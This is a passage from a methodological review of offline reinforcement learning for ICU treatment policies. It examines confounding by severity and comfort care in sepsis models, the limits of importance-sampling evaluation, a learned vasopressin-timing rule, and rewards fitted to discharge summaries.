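| Three months, predicted disability subtracted | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Three months, predicted disability and predicted worsening subtracted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One year, predicted disability subtracted | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

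One point of disability is worth 0.167 in these units, so even the largest gain is less than a tenth of a point.

Predicted disability depends only on facts from before treatment, and both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting it changes each policy's value by the same amount. With perfect estimates, the correction would therefore leave the gain unchanged, but the estimates were evidently imperfect. The patient's state had only 421 features, so the prediction may have used information about severity that the state lacked, or the networks may have fitted severity badly. The algorithm may also have learned a different policy from the new reward. Whatever the cause, a gain that disappears under this correction is unreliable.

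Rhee attributes the bias in favour of the learned policy to severity entering through the reward, but this doesn't fully explain why the bias runs in that direction. Severity biases the comparison toward whichever policy resembles the treatment of patients who were likely to do well anyway, which could be the learned policy or the doctors'.

Another weakness of the three-month comparison is that the corrected reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. Neither one-year reward includes these terms, so the one-year comparison is cleaner, and it shows the gain disappearing after the correction. The correction could also have removed some of the real benefit. Rhee estimates that share at no more than 27%, and restoring that much would raise the three-month figure from +0.0033 to +0.0045.

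Before the correction, the gain of +0.0101 had passed a common check for hidden confounders, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value was very high, at 18.37, but to calculate it Rhee had to divide the gain by its standard error. A more precise estimate would therefore get a higher E-value even if the confounding were just as bad.

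Neither the new states nor the corrected reward can remove the effect of severity that nobody recorded.

### A model that gave less as lactate rose

Ren and Liao (2026) examine comfort care in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment. But patients with very high lactate are often dying, and their doctors may withdraw vasopressors once the aim becomes comfort. A model trained on decisions made for both aims could learn that high lactate calls for less treatment, an error Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry.

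MedDT and HCT-RL are two models trained on MIMIC-III to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. Each takes in up to six four-hour windows of data, with 44 variables per window. MedDT, a Decision Transformer, learns to predict the doctor's dose from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and the total reward still to come. HCT-RL doesn't receive the earlier doses, and it combines imitation with offline reinforcement learning.

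MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was 65.29, against 63.43. The lower error is unsurprising, because MedDT had the previous dose as an input and could copy it.

Ren and Liao then altered patients' measurements in three audits and observed how the recommendations changed.

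The creatinine audit adds random noise only to creatinine, on the assumption that a sound policy's recommendations should barely change. MedDT's recommendations moved by 0.060 on average and HCT-RL's by 0.032. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, the figures were 0.062 and 0.003. However, a policy that gave every patient the same dose would get a perfect score. Creatinine also matters for treatment, since patients with failing kidneys may be unable to get rid of extra fluid.

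The lactate audit sets every test patient's lactate to the same value in all windows and repeats this at 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above. At each level, it averages the amount of treatment the model recommends. The score is the rank correlation between lactate level and average treatment, which is +1 if treatment rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. HCT-RL scored +1.00, with treatment rising by about 10% in total. MedDT scored −0.67. Its recommended treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered at the highest levels.

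The blood-pressure audit lowers the patient's pressure in ten steps, once alone and once while heart rate and lactate also rise. Ren and Liao expect the vasopressor dose to climb faster when all three get worse. HCT-RL's dose did, but MedDT's climbed at about the same rate either way in MIMIC-III. In MIMIC-IV, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate also worsened. The MIMIC-IV result is worrying, but the MIMIC-III result is less clearly a fault because doctors adjust vasopressors mainly to reach a target pressure.

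### What the lactate audit measured

According to the abstract, MedDT reduces the vasopressor dose as lactate rises, but the lactate audit measures only a combination of fluid and vasopressor, the square root of the sum of their squares. If higher lactate changed the recommended fluid from 4 units to 2 and the vasopressor from 3 units to 4, this combined number would fall from 5 to about 4.5 even though the vasopressor dose had risen by a third. Doctors might make this switch for a patient whose lactate stays high after plenty of fluid. Separate curves for fluid and vasopressor would show whether MedDT was doing the same.

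The rank correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a policy that raised treatment by a tenth of a percent at each step would score +1.00 too. Ren and Liao report this audit for only one training run of each model, and they did not repeat it on MIMIC-IV. They acknowledge that variation between runs needs more study.

Some of the altered patients are very unlikely to exist. For example, a patient with normal blood pressure and no vasopressor may be assigned a lactate five standard deviations above average for 24 hours. MedDT's inputs still include the doses that doctors chose for this patient's real lactate, and the total reward still to come, which presumably indicates whether the patient will survive. A patient who has extreme lactate, gets little treatment and survives is probably not in shock, and the lactate may come from liver disease or a seizure. If MedDT has learned this,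 it could lower the dose without having learned anything from comfort care.

### Was comfort care responsible?

Comfort care is common among patients who die in intensive care. In *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2019) studied 6,436 MIMIC-III patients who died within 30 days of admission to intensive care. Fewer than 1% died after a failed resuscitation attempt, and the researchers inferred from this that the vast majority died because curative treatment had ended. That may overstate the share, since a patient can refuse resuscitation and still die on full doses of every drug.

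The aim of treatment usually changes during the stay. Purcell, Tignanelli and colleagues, in *Predictors of Change in Code Status from Time of Admission to Death*, examined 2,625 surgical patients who died in American hospitals. On admission to intensive care, 92.8% had no limits on their treatment. By the time they died, 61.4% were on comfort care, 24.3% had an order not to resuscitate, and 14.3% still had no limits.

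It is less certain that such cases were in Ren and Liao's training data. They say their pipeline follows that of the AI Clinician, whose developers excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. Two other studies built on the same pipeline, *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) and *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Sepsis* (2025), report keeping this exclusion. An earlier one, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), does not list it. Ren and Liao don't say whether they applied it. If they did, they had already removed the clearest examples of the behaviour they blame.

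The exclusion would not have caught every case, because it covers only patients who came off a vasopressor. A patient whose family declined the drug from the start would remain. However, the standard MIMIC-III data end 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. Among the least ill third of Ramazzotti and colleagues' patients, half lived for about eight days or more after admission, so their doctors probably switched to comfort care after the data would have ended. But the sickest third died after a median of about two days. Some comfort-care decisions could therefore have stayed in the data, particularly for patients with the highest lactate, but nobody has counted them.

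Comparing the two models doesn't identify the cause either, because they differ in too many ways. HCT-RL isn't given earlier doses or the reward still to come, and it also learns to predict the patient's next condition and optimises an estimated reward. In its imitation step, an error on a dose above a near-zero threshold counts 21 times as much as an error on a dose of zero. That weighting alone might teach it to treat sick patients more heavily. Hiding the earlier doses doesn't remove comfort care from the data, because HCT-RL still learns to imitate the doses doctors gave afterwards. The researchers would have to change one feature at a time to find out which matters.

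### Weights that can favour comfort care

Ren and Liao also say that HCT-RL's propensity weights suppress the influence of comfort care. The model estimates how likely each dose was, given the patient's recorded history, and gives less weight to the more likely doses.

Suppose a hundred patients have the same recorded state. Eighty get a vasopressor, and twenty do not because they are on comfort care. If each decision is weighted by 1 divided by its probability, each decision to treat gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each comfort-care decision gets 1/0.2 = 5. The twenty comfort-care decisions together then count as much as the other eighty. Such weights reduce the influence of comfort care only where it is the usual choice. They depend only on recorded variables, so they cannot separate a patient on comfort care from one whose doctor thought the drug unnecessary.

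HCT-RL might have passed the lactate audit because of comfort care. Patients on comfort care stop their drugs, and most die soon afterwards, so an algorithm that maximises survival learns to keep treating. The same hidden change of aim can push an imitation model towards less treatment and a reinforcement-learning model towards more. Confounding by severity pushes the reinforcement-learning model towards less treatment, and the published results don't show whether this effect or that of comfort care is larger.

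Agreement with guidelines also does not show that a policy would help patients. Ren and Liao accept this, describing their audits as a necessary safety screen and saying that a policy that passes may still need a clinical trial. But passing may not be necessary, since a policy that improved on a guideline could fail an audit based on it, and Liu and colleagues note that many sepsis guidelines lack strong empirical support. Adrenaline, one of the vasopressors, can itself raise lactate, so more of the drug is not always the right response to a higher reading.

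### The labels were in the database

Ren and Liao write that the historical data have no goal-of-care labels. Their 44 variables apparently included none, but MIMIC-III has them. Staff chart each patient's code status, which specifies whether to give full treatment, withhold resuscitation or a breathing tube, or provide comfort measures only. reprodICU's *CODE STATUS*, a guide to finding these entries in several intensive-care databases, gives their location and charting times in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

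Other researchers have used this information. *Vital-sign circadian rhythms in patients prior to discharge from an ICU* excluded MIMIC-III patients with any such limit because it indicated a departure from typical care. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* used MIMIC-IV to collect the dates and times of code status changes. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* took comfort-care orders and their timing from the physician order-entry system at the Boston hospital that supplies both databases.

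A direct test of the explanation would therefore have been possible:

1. Mark every window that follows an entry of "comfort measures only".
2. Plot the fluid and vasopressor doses that doctors gave against lactate, with and without the marked windows. If comfort care causes the inverse pattern, the pattern should weaken or disappear without them.
3. Retrain MedDT without the marked windows and repeat the lactate audit over several training runs.
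4. As a control, put those windows back, remove the same number from patients who died while still on full treatment, and retrain again. This would show whether removing any group of very ill patients has the same effect.

If the fall in treatment disappeared in step 3 but not in step 4, that would be good evidence for Ren and Liao's explanation. If it remained in both steps, they would need another explanation.

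Chart entries for comfort care are imperfect labels. A doctor may reduce the drugs while the family is still deciding, hours before anyone updates the chart, so an analyst could drop the 12 hours of data before each entry and check whether the result changes. Patients with no entry may not have been on full treatment. An order not to resuscitate shouldn't count as comfort care, because the patient may still want every other treatment.

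### One objective inferred from two aims

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect on an inferred objective. Doctors treat 100 patients with moderate lactate and 100 with very high lactate. They never give a vasopressor to patients on comfort care. The last two rows apply the Boltzmann equation for two options, with α = 1.

| | Moderate lactate | Very high lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on full treatment | 95 | 60 |
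| Share of these given a vasopressor | 80% | 95% |
| Patients on comfort care | 5 | 40 |
| Share of all patients given a vasopressor | 76% | 57% |
| Inferred advantage of treating, full treatment only | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| Inferred advantage of treating, all patients | 1.15 | 0.28 |

When the aim is survival, these doctors treat more readily as lactate rises. In the pooled data, they appear to treat less readily as it rises. An analyst would therefore infer that they see less value in treating patients as they get sicker, though no doctor in the example has that objective with any patient.

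The pooled objective can also change when the share of patients receiving comfort care changes. In the least ill third of Ramazzotti and colleagues' patients, the share with a do-not-resuscitate order rose from 14% in 2002–2005 to 26% in 2008–2011. If comfort care became similarly more common, objectives inferred from the two periods would differ even if doctors had treated patients with each aim exactly as before.

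The mixture also varies between groups of patients. Ren and Liao worry that toxic mimicry will do the most harm to disadvantaged groups if they receive comfort care more often. But Purcell and colleagues found that Black patients who died had lower odds than White patients of moving from full treatment to some limit (odds ratio 0.46). This suggests that a model trained mainly on White patients could learn to reduce treatment at high lactate, then recommend the same for Black patients who had not agreed to any limit.

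If the state included code status, an analyst could infer a separate objective for each aim. The AI Clinician's developers instead excluded cases in which treatment was withdrawn, which is reasonable for a policy meant to maximise survival. But someone studying values would lose the cases in which people most openly weighed a longer life against suffering.

Even with perfect labels, these cases would not directly show what doctors value. Ramazzotti and colleagues point out that patients are often too ill to decide, and a relative or other representative decides for them. If a doctor then stops a vasopressor, her action is evidence that she respects the decision, but she may have wanted to continue treatment.

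## Guidelines for learning treatment policies from records

Checks for errors of this kind have existed since 2018. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the usual methods for judging a learned sepsis policy and found that these methods could not reliably separate good policies from bad ones. Seven of the group then wrote a short comment for *Nature Medicine*, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). They included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who had helped develop the AI Clinician, one of the policies that needed checking, and Doshi-Velez, who co-wrote both studies of what doctors want from blood-pressure drugs.

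The guidelines suggest that readers of a study that learns a treatment policy from records ask three questions. Did the model have every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Would the policy behave as intended with new patients?

### What the doctors knew

Gottesman and colleagues argue that a model, like a doctor, can't choose a vasopressor dose sensibly without knowing about the patient's heart disease or the past 24 hours. Missing information also makes any estimate of the policy's performance unreliable. In their example, early fluid may look harmful because the sickest patients tend to get it first.

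No statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers ask clinicians whether the records contain all the information that guides current practice. In the example of the hundred patients, the clinician could easily have explained her forty prescriptions.

Even when the records contain the right information, the model's definition of a state can lose it. The researchers tested this on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 dose combinations. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

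Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because similar doses may work about equally well. Still, a doctor would have little reason to follow treatment recommendations that changed each time the model was retrained.

### Seventeen patients out of 17,000

Importance sampling, the basis of many off-policy evaluation methods, reweights past patients to resemble patients treated under the new policy:

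estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Here N is the number of patients, R is a patient's total reward and w is the patient's weight. The weight has one factor for each decision:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

In each factor, π is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment that the patient received, and b is the doctors' probability of giving it. If doctors chose that treatment 20% of the time in that state and the new policy would choose it 60% of the time, the factor is 3. If there are no hidden confounders, the estimate is right on average.

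Many learned policies recommend a single treatment for each state. A patient whose doctor departed from such a policy even once has a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate. Suppose 17,000 patients each have ten treatment decisions, and doctors agree with the policy half the time. The share of patients whose doctors followed it throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, which leaves about 17 patients. One more death among those 17 would raise estimated mortality by about 6 percentage points.

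The number left depends heavily on the rate of agreement and the number of decisions:

| Agreement at each decision | Patients left after 10 decisions | Patients left after 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 480 | 14 |
| 80% | 1,825 | 196 |
| 90% | 5,928 | 2,067 |

Gottesman and colleagues found that real data can provide just as few usable records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 received treatment that matched the policy they had learned throughout. If five of those 25 died, the true death rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 41%. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients.

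The 25 patients who remain also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour windows compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay offers fewer chances for the clinicians and the policy to disagree. An estimate based on them is of little use for patients who need days of treatment.

Counting the remaining patients can still overstate the evidence, because a few may have much larger weights than the rest. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish corrects for this:

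effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099, or about 4. In Rhee's stroke study, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was nearly a quadrillion. Rhee cites 10% of patients as a common minimum. To keep 10% of patients over 13 windows, doctors would have to agree with a fixed policy about 84% of the time in every window.

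Gottesman and colleagues conclude that these methods are most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. They also suggest in the preprint that a policy could offer several treatments for each state and let the doctor choose. More past patients would then count towards the estimate of the policy's value, and the doctor could use what she sees at the bedside. But the estimate would assume that she chooses at random, with the probabilities the policy assigns, so it would not measure the benefit of her judgment.

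### Five estimates of one policy

The choice of estimation method can affect how good a policy appears. Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their data into training and test sets 50 times. Each time, they learned a policy using 750 states and estimated its value with five methods. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per window. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30.

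Two of the methods used ordinary importance weights and gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A third, which simulated patients with a model of how their conditions change, gave the learned policy a value of about 70. This value was steady across the 50 divisions but not credible. With average stays of 13 windows, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of only about 50, so a value of 70 would require both that nobody died and that stays were about half as long.

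The other two methods rescaled the weights, which introduces some bias but keeps the results within a sensible range. One of them also used the model's predictions to reduce the effect of chance, and with this method the learned policy appeared better than the doctors'. The other method didn't use the model. Its estimates varied more, and the learned policy no longer appeared better.

Without the model, never giving fluid or a vasopressor appeared to be the best policy. This was because the estimate counted only untreated patients, who were less ill to begin with. Komorowski and colleagues gave Jeter and colleagues the same explanation for a similar result.

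The AI Clinician's developers supported their policy with a plot of mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose. Gottesman and colleagues also tested this plot. The learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anyone all produced the expected U-shape, with the lowest mortality where doses matched. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

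The dose levels help explain this. The researchers divided the doses into four equal-sized groups, but a few patients received far more than everyone else, so the typical dose in each of the lower three groups was close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommended the top level, its curve mostly showed that patients on large doses died more often. The researchers advised against such plots, but the AI Clinician paper, which had three of the same authors, used one a few months later.

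### Strange advice from a sensible reward

Even with complete data and a perfect estimate, a policy can fail because the researchers chose the wrong objective. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding only blood pressure could cause long-term harm through excessive vasopressor doses. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of care change.

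The guidelines' main check is to examine what the policy recommends and why. In the preprint, this revealed two errors that an average score could hide. One sepsis policy recommended minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried. Another policy, which covered only when to ventilate patients, recommended ventilation far more often than doctors used it. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options, the policy stopped recommending excess ventilation.

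Researchers can also change a patient's measurements and see whether the advice changes sensibly, as Ren and Liao did in their audits of lactate, creatinine and blood pressure. They can also change the reward. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) learned ventilator settings from 1,118 Dutch intensive-care admissions for COVID-19. Their reward combined short-term improvements in breathing with long-term results, including survival and length of stay, and they tried six balances between the two.

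The researchers trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each, one limited to small changes in settings. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well on the balance used to train them. When the researchers scored those policies on the other five balances, 44% did poorly on at least some. Checking policies against other balances is a useful filter, but with so many candidates, some will score well by luck. All six balances also depend on the same patient records, so a hidden confounder could distort every score.

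### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Clinicians may know that a variable is missing but not how much it matters. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence treatment before a conclusion no longer held.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, measure how strongly unrecorded factors influence treatment with a number, Γ. It is the largest factor by which the odds of getting a treatment can differ between two patients who have the same record but differ in something unrecorded. At Γ = 1, unrecorded factors have no influence on treatment. If doctors treat 69% of one group of patients and 31% of another group with the same records, the odds are about 2.23 and 0.45, so Γ is about 5.

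One study used a sepsis simulator to compare two policies that differed only in whether patients got antibiotics on arrival. A hidden variable affected both the patient's prospects and the chance of getting antibiotics, with Γ at 5. The study calculated the best and worst value each policy could have for a given assumed Γ. Antibiotics remained clearly better until the assumed Γ reached 5.6, whereas a cruder calculation could support that conclusion only up to 1.75.

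This result applies to simulated patients and assumes that hidden factors affect only the first decision. Namkoong and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that staff follow standard protocols afterwards. That may be reasonable for antibiotics on arrival, but doctors adjust vasopressors throughout a patient's stay and can see the patient each time.

When a hidden factor affects every decision, the bias from even weak confounding grows with each one. In an example from the paper, the treatment has no effect, and half of patients will do well whether or not they receive it. With Γ at 2, doctors treat 59% of the patients who will do well and 41% of the others at each decision. After one decision, 59% of treated patients do well. After ten, 97% of patients who were treated every time do well, compared with 3% of those who were never treated.

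The clinician in the example of the hundred patients treats every grey patient and nobody else, so no finite Γ describes her decisions. Even if she made the opposite choice for one patient in ten of each type, Γ would be 81. When doctors respond consistently to something unrecorded, Γ may therefore be far too large for such an analysis to support any conclusion.

### What later studies report

Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 60 studies that estimated the effects of treatments given repeatedly in intensive care. Twenty of these used reinforcement learning. The reviewers looked for three assumptions that such estimates need:

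- The data include every confounder. 35% of studies did not mention this.
- Patients of every relevant type had some chance of getting each treatment. 68% did not mention this.
- A treatment has the same effect however the patient came to receive it. 88% did not mention this.

Only six of the 60 studies mentioned or checked all three assumptions. This is a strict test, because the third assumption is often plausible for drugs and nobody has a way to check it. Some studies also came out before the guidelines. But the first two assumptions correspond closely to the guidelines' questions about missing variables and sample size, and the reinforcement-learning studies were generally worse at mentioning the assumptions. Of the 16 reinforcement-learning studies that used real patient data, eight used the U-shaped plot, and six of those reported no other evaluation of their policy.

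*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a longer sequence of evidence. Researchers should justify the states, actions and reward, show that the data can support the comparison, estimate the policy's value, and test how much that estimate changes under different assumptions. They should then study the policy in new patients and monitor it once it is in use. Zhao wants each paper to report its effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, and the stage of this sequence it has reached. The paper is a narrative review and does not count how many studies meet these standards, so it can't show whether reporting has improved since 2022.

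Zhao also recommends using at least two types of off-policy estimate. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment using simulated patients, makes a similar case. Importance sampling estimates vary widely when a policy differs from doctors' practice, and simulation depends on the accuracy of its model, so agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either alone. In Rhee's stroke study, two estimates for the uncorrected reward differed by 0.055, four times the largest gain the study reported. With severity subtracted, they differed by 0.007, which was within Rhee's limit of 0.02 but still larger than the estimated gain.

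Agreement between the two methods does not rule out a confounder that affects both. For a policy of never treating the hundred patients, importance sampling uses only the sixty who went without the drug, so it gives the same false survival rate of 95% as a model built from the hundred patients' records.

### Vasopressin put to the three questions

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) shows how far good practice has come. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues learned a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

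Under the rule, 87% of the external patients would have received vasopressin, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences.

The data left out the source of the infection, which bacteria caused it, and how soon doctors dealt with the source, for example by draining an abscess. Doctors may not know all of this when they decide on vasopressin, but they may have a good idea. Because doctors add vasopressin when patients get worse, the usual confounding by severity would probably make it look harmful, so it can't easily explain the benefit. Comfort care could explain it, however. If doctors withheld a second drug from dying patients because of an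 agreed limit on treatment, those patients would count as departures from the rule, and their deaths would make the rule look better.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for hidden confounding in several ways, including two tests in which an apparent effect was meant to indicate bias. In one, they looked for an effect on whether patients died in an odd or even time block, which no treatment rule should influence. But a very ill patient is about as likely to die in an odd block as in an even one, so this test could easily miss hidden severity. In the other, they evaluated a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. A benefit from this rule would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect either bias or a real benefit of starting early.

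**Effective sample size.** Doctors have fewer ways to disagree with a policy when deciding whether to start one drug than when choosing among 25 dose combinations, but the rule still recommended vasopressin for 5,698 more patients than received it. At most 4,519 of the 10,217 patients could therefore have been treated as the rule recommended throughout, and fewer if they also had to start vasopressin in the recommended hour. The rule also differs greatly from usual practice, and Gottesman and colleagues consider such methods least reliable for policies that do.

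**Behaviour with new patients.** Testing in so many hospitals is a strength, since a rule that only reflected one hospital's habits would probably do worse elsewhere. The reward is a greater concern because it combined survival with lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a policy could increase its reward by giving vasopressin even if no more patients survived. The estimated gain of 31 points of reward therefore can't be read as a number of lives saved, although the researchers also examined each component separately.

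*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians interpreting such studies, compares the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. In those trials, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 1.04, so the guide describes the new benefit as larger than expected. The difference is smaller than it looks because the study reported odds rather than relative risk. With about 41% of patients dying, 19% lower odds correspond to a relative risk of roughly 0.88, just inside the trials' range. The trials also mostly address whether the drug helps, whereas the rule is about when to start it.

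In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Showing that would require a trial comparing care with and without the rule. Prospective trials of any kind are rare for learned treatment policies. The review mentioned earlier included only three among its 50 studies.

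A related trial may partly settle when to start vasopressin. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho are alternating between two strategies in random order. Under one, doctors should add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1, and under the other they should wait until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the learned rule's general advice to start sooner. It would not show that the rule works better than a simple threshold, because the trial does not test the rule.

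### Which checks work for inferred objectives?

This guidance is for policies whose reward the researchers wrote down. Someone who wants to infer the doctors' own objective needs to adapt it.

As with the bed shortage, a missing variable that influenced the decision can make an inferred objective wrong even if the variable had no effect on survival. An analyst would therefore have to ask doctors about the constraints they worked under as well as the signs they noticed.

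Effective sample size does not apply directly to inferring objectives. The Bayesian method that Yu and colleagues used for ventilation scores every recorded decision, so it does not exclude patients whose treatment differed from a policy's recommendation. But many of those decisions give no information about what doctors want, because every plausible objective would lead to the same treatment. It would be more useful to count the patients for whom the leading candidate objectives would lead to different treatments. That number may have been small in the ventilator study, where very different weights matched almost the same share of decisions.

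Following the advice to stay close to normal practice can make a doctor's objectives harder to infer. Excluding rare treatments makes a policy easier to evaluate, but a doctor's rare choices may reveal the most about her priorities. For example, a doctor who occasionally gives a very high dose shows how much risk she will accept when a patient is dying. However, rare choices are also the ones she is most likely to have made for an unrecorded reason.

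Roggeveen and colleagues' test has a similar drawback. A policy that scores well on all six balances of the reward appeals to someone who must choose a treatment without knowing the right balance. But if doctors followed that policy, their decisions would fit all six fairly well, and an analyst would struggle to tell which balance they had in mind.

Sensitivity analysis carries over better. In the invented tumour example, the doctor's decision not to treat patient C implied that she cared more about side effects than about the tumour. Treatment appeared to shrink C's tumour by 0.10 and worsen side effects by the same amount. If the true reduction was 0.09, her decision would be consistent with a weight of up to 0.53 on the tumour, so the conclusion would no longer follow. If the true reduction was 0.20, the conclusion would be stronger. An analyst could report how far the estimates could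 be off in each direction before the inferred priorities no longer hold. However, this covers only errors in the estimated effects, and the doctor may also have been mistaken about those effects.

A trial is the best test of a policy, but it does not test an inferred objective, because a policy can save lives whether or not doctors had been pursuing the objective behind it. A better test of the objective would be to predict how doctors will respond to a change, such as the switch to a stronger vasopressor imagined earlier. An analyst could use the objective to predict the new doses before the switch, and afterwards check whether those predictions were more accurate than those of a model trained only to imitate past decisions.

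## Clinical notes and clinicians' own accounts

Doctors write down much of what the charted measurements leave out. A discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay, may record why the team stopped a drug, how the patient looked on arrival and what the family asked for. Researchers have begun to learn objectives from these summaries. Others have shown clinicians a policy's recommendations and recorded their reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

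### A reward fitted to discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used the summaries of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. Their method doesn't assume that doctors' decisions were nearly optimal, as inverse reinforcement learning does. It needs only a judgement of which hospital stays went better. They had 25,370 stays, each with up to 72 hours of data in four-hour windows, and used the standard 25 dose combinations. The method has four steps:

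1. Keep the narrative parts of each summary, such as the history of the illness, the course of the stay and the discharge instructions. Leave out laboratory tables and imaging reports. Add the patient's dialysis status, initial organ failure score and length of stay in intensive care.
2. Have a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, score the stay from 1 to 5. A 1 is an abrupt and possibly avoidable death, and a 2 is a prolonged or expected one. Survivors get a 3 for a very poor outcome, a 4 for partial recovery and a 5 for good recovery. The model also rates, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary is about sepsis treatment.
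3. Pair stays that have different scores, and treat the one with the higher score as preferred.
4. Train a neural network to give each window a reward, based on the patient's measurements and doses, so that the preferred stay in each pair tends to have the higher total.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(stay i is preferred to stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

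R is the total reward for a stay. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann model, but it compares whole stays instead of treatments. If one stay's total is higher by 1, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Tan and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs of stays whose scores were further apart and whose summaries were more informative.

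They compared the learned reward with one that counts only survival. The figures below are rank correlations between a stay's total reward and each outcome:

| Outcome | Reward from notes | Reward for survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Days alive without organ support, first week | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Discharge destination (home is best) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Average vasopressor dose | −0.30 | −0.15 |

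Shuffling the scores between patients and retraining the reward nearly eliminated the correlations, so the scores contained information about how patients fared.

Tan and colleagues then learned a policy from each reward and measured how far doctors' doses were from the policy's recommendations. For each additional standard deviation of distance from the notes-based policy, patients had 0.84 fewer days without organ support, and their shock took 7.8 hours longer to resolve. For the survival-based policy, the figures were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. Distance from either policy was about equally associated with death. The pattern was similar, though mostly weaker, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

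This evaluation has the same weakness as the U-shaped plots that Gottesman and colleagues advised against. Both measures of recovery also depend on vasopressor use, since a day on a vasopressor counts as organ support and shock isn't over until the drug stops. If a policy usually recommends low doses, the patients whose treatment differs most from it will be those on high doses, who do worse on both measures by definition.

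Patients whose doses were further from those of a policy that chose at random had 0.21 more days without organ support, and their shock resolved 4.2 hours sooner. Neither result is likely to be chance. With dose levels numbered 0 to 4, a random choice is on average 2 levels away from no drug but only 1.2 levels away from the middle dose. Patients who needed no drug were therefore further from the random policy than patients on moderate doses, and they also recovered faster. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent and caution that none of these comparisons establishes cause and effect.

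### What the notes add, and what comes with them

A summary may mention that a patient looked grey, and this could affect the score for the stay. But the reward network receives only measurements and doses, so its reward can't depend on whether the patient looked grey.

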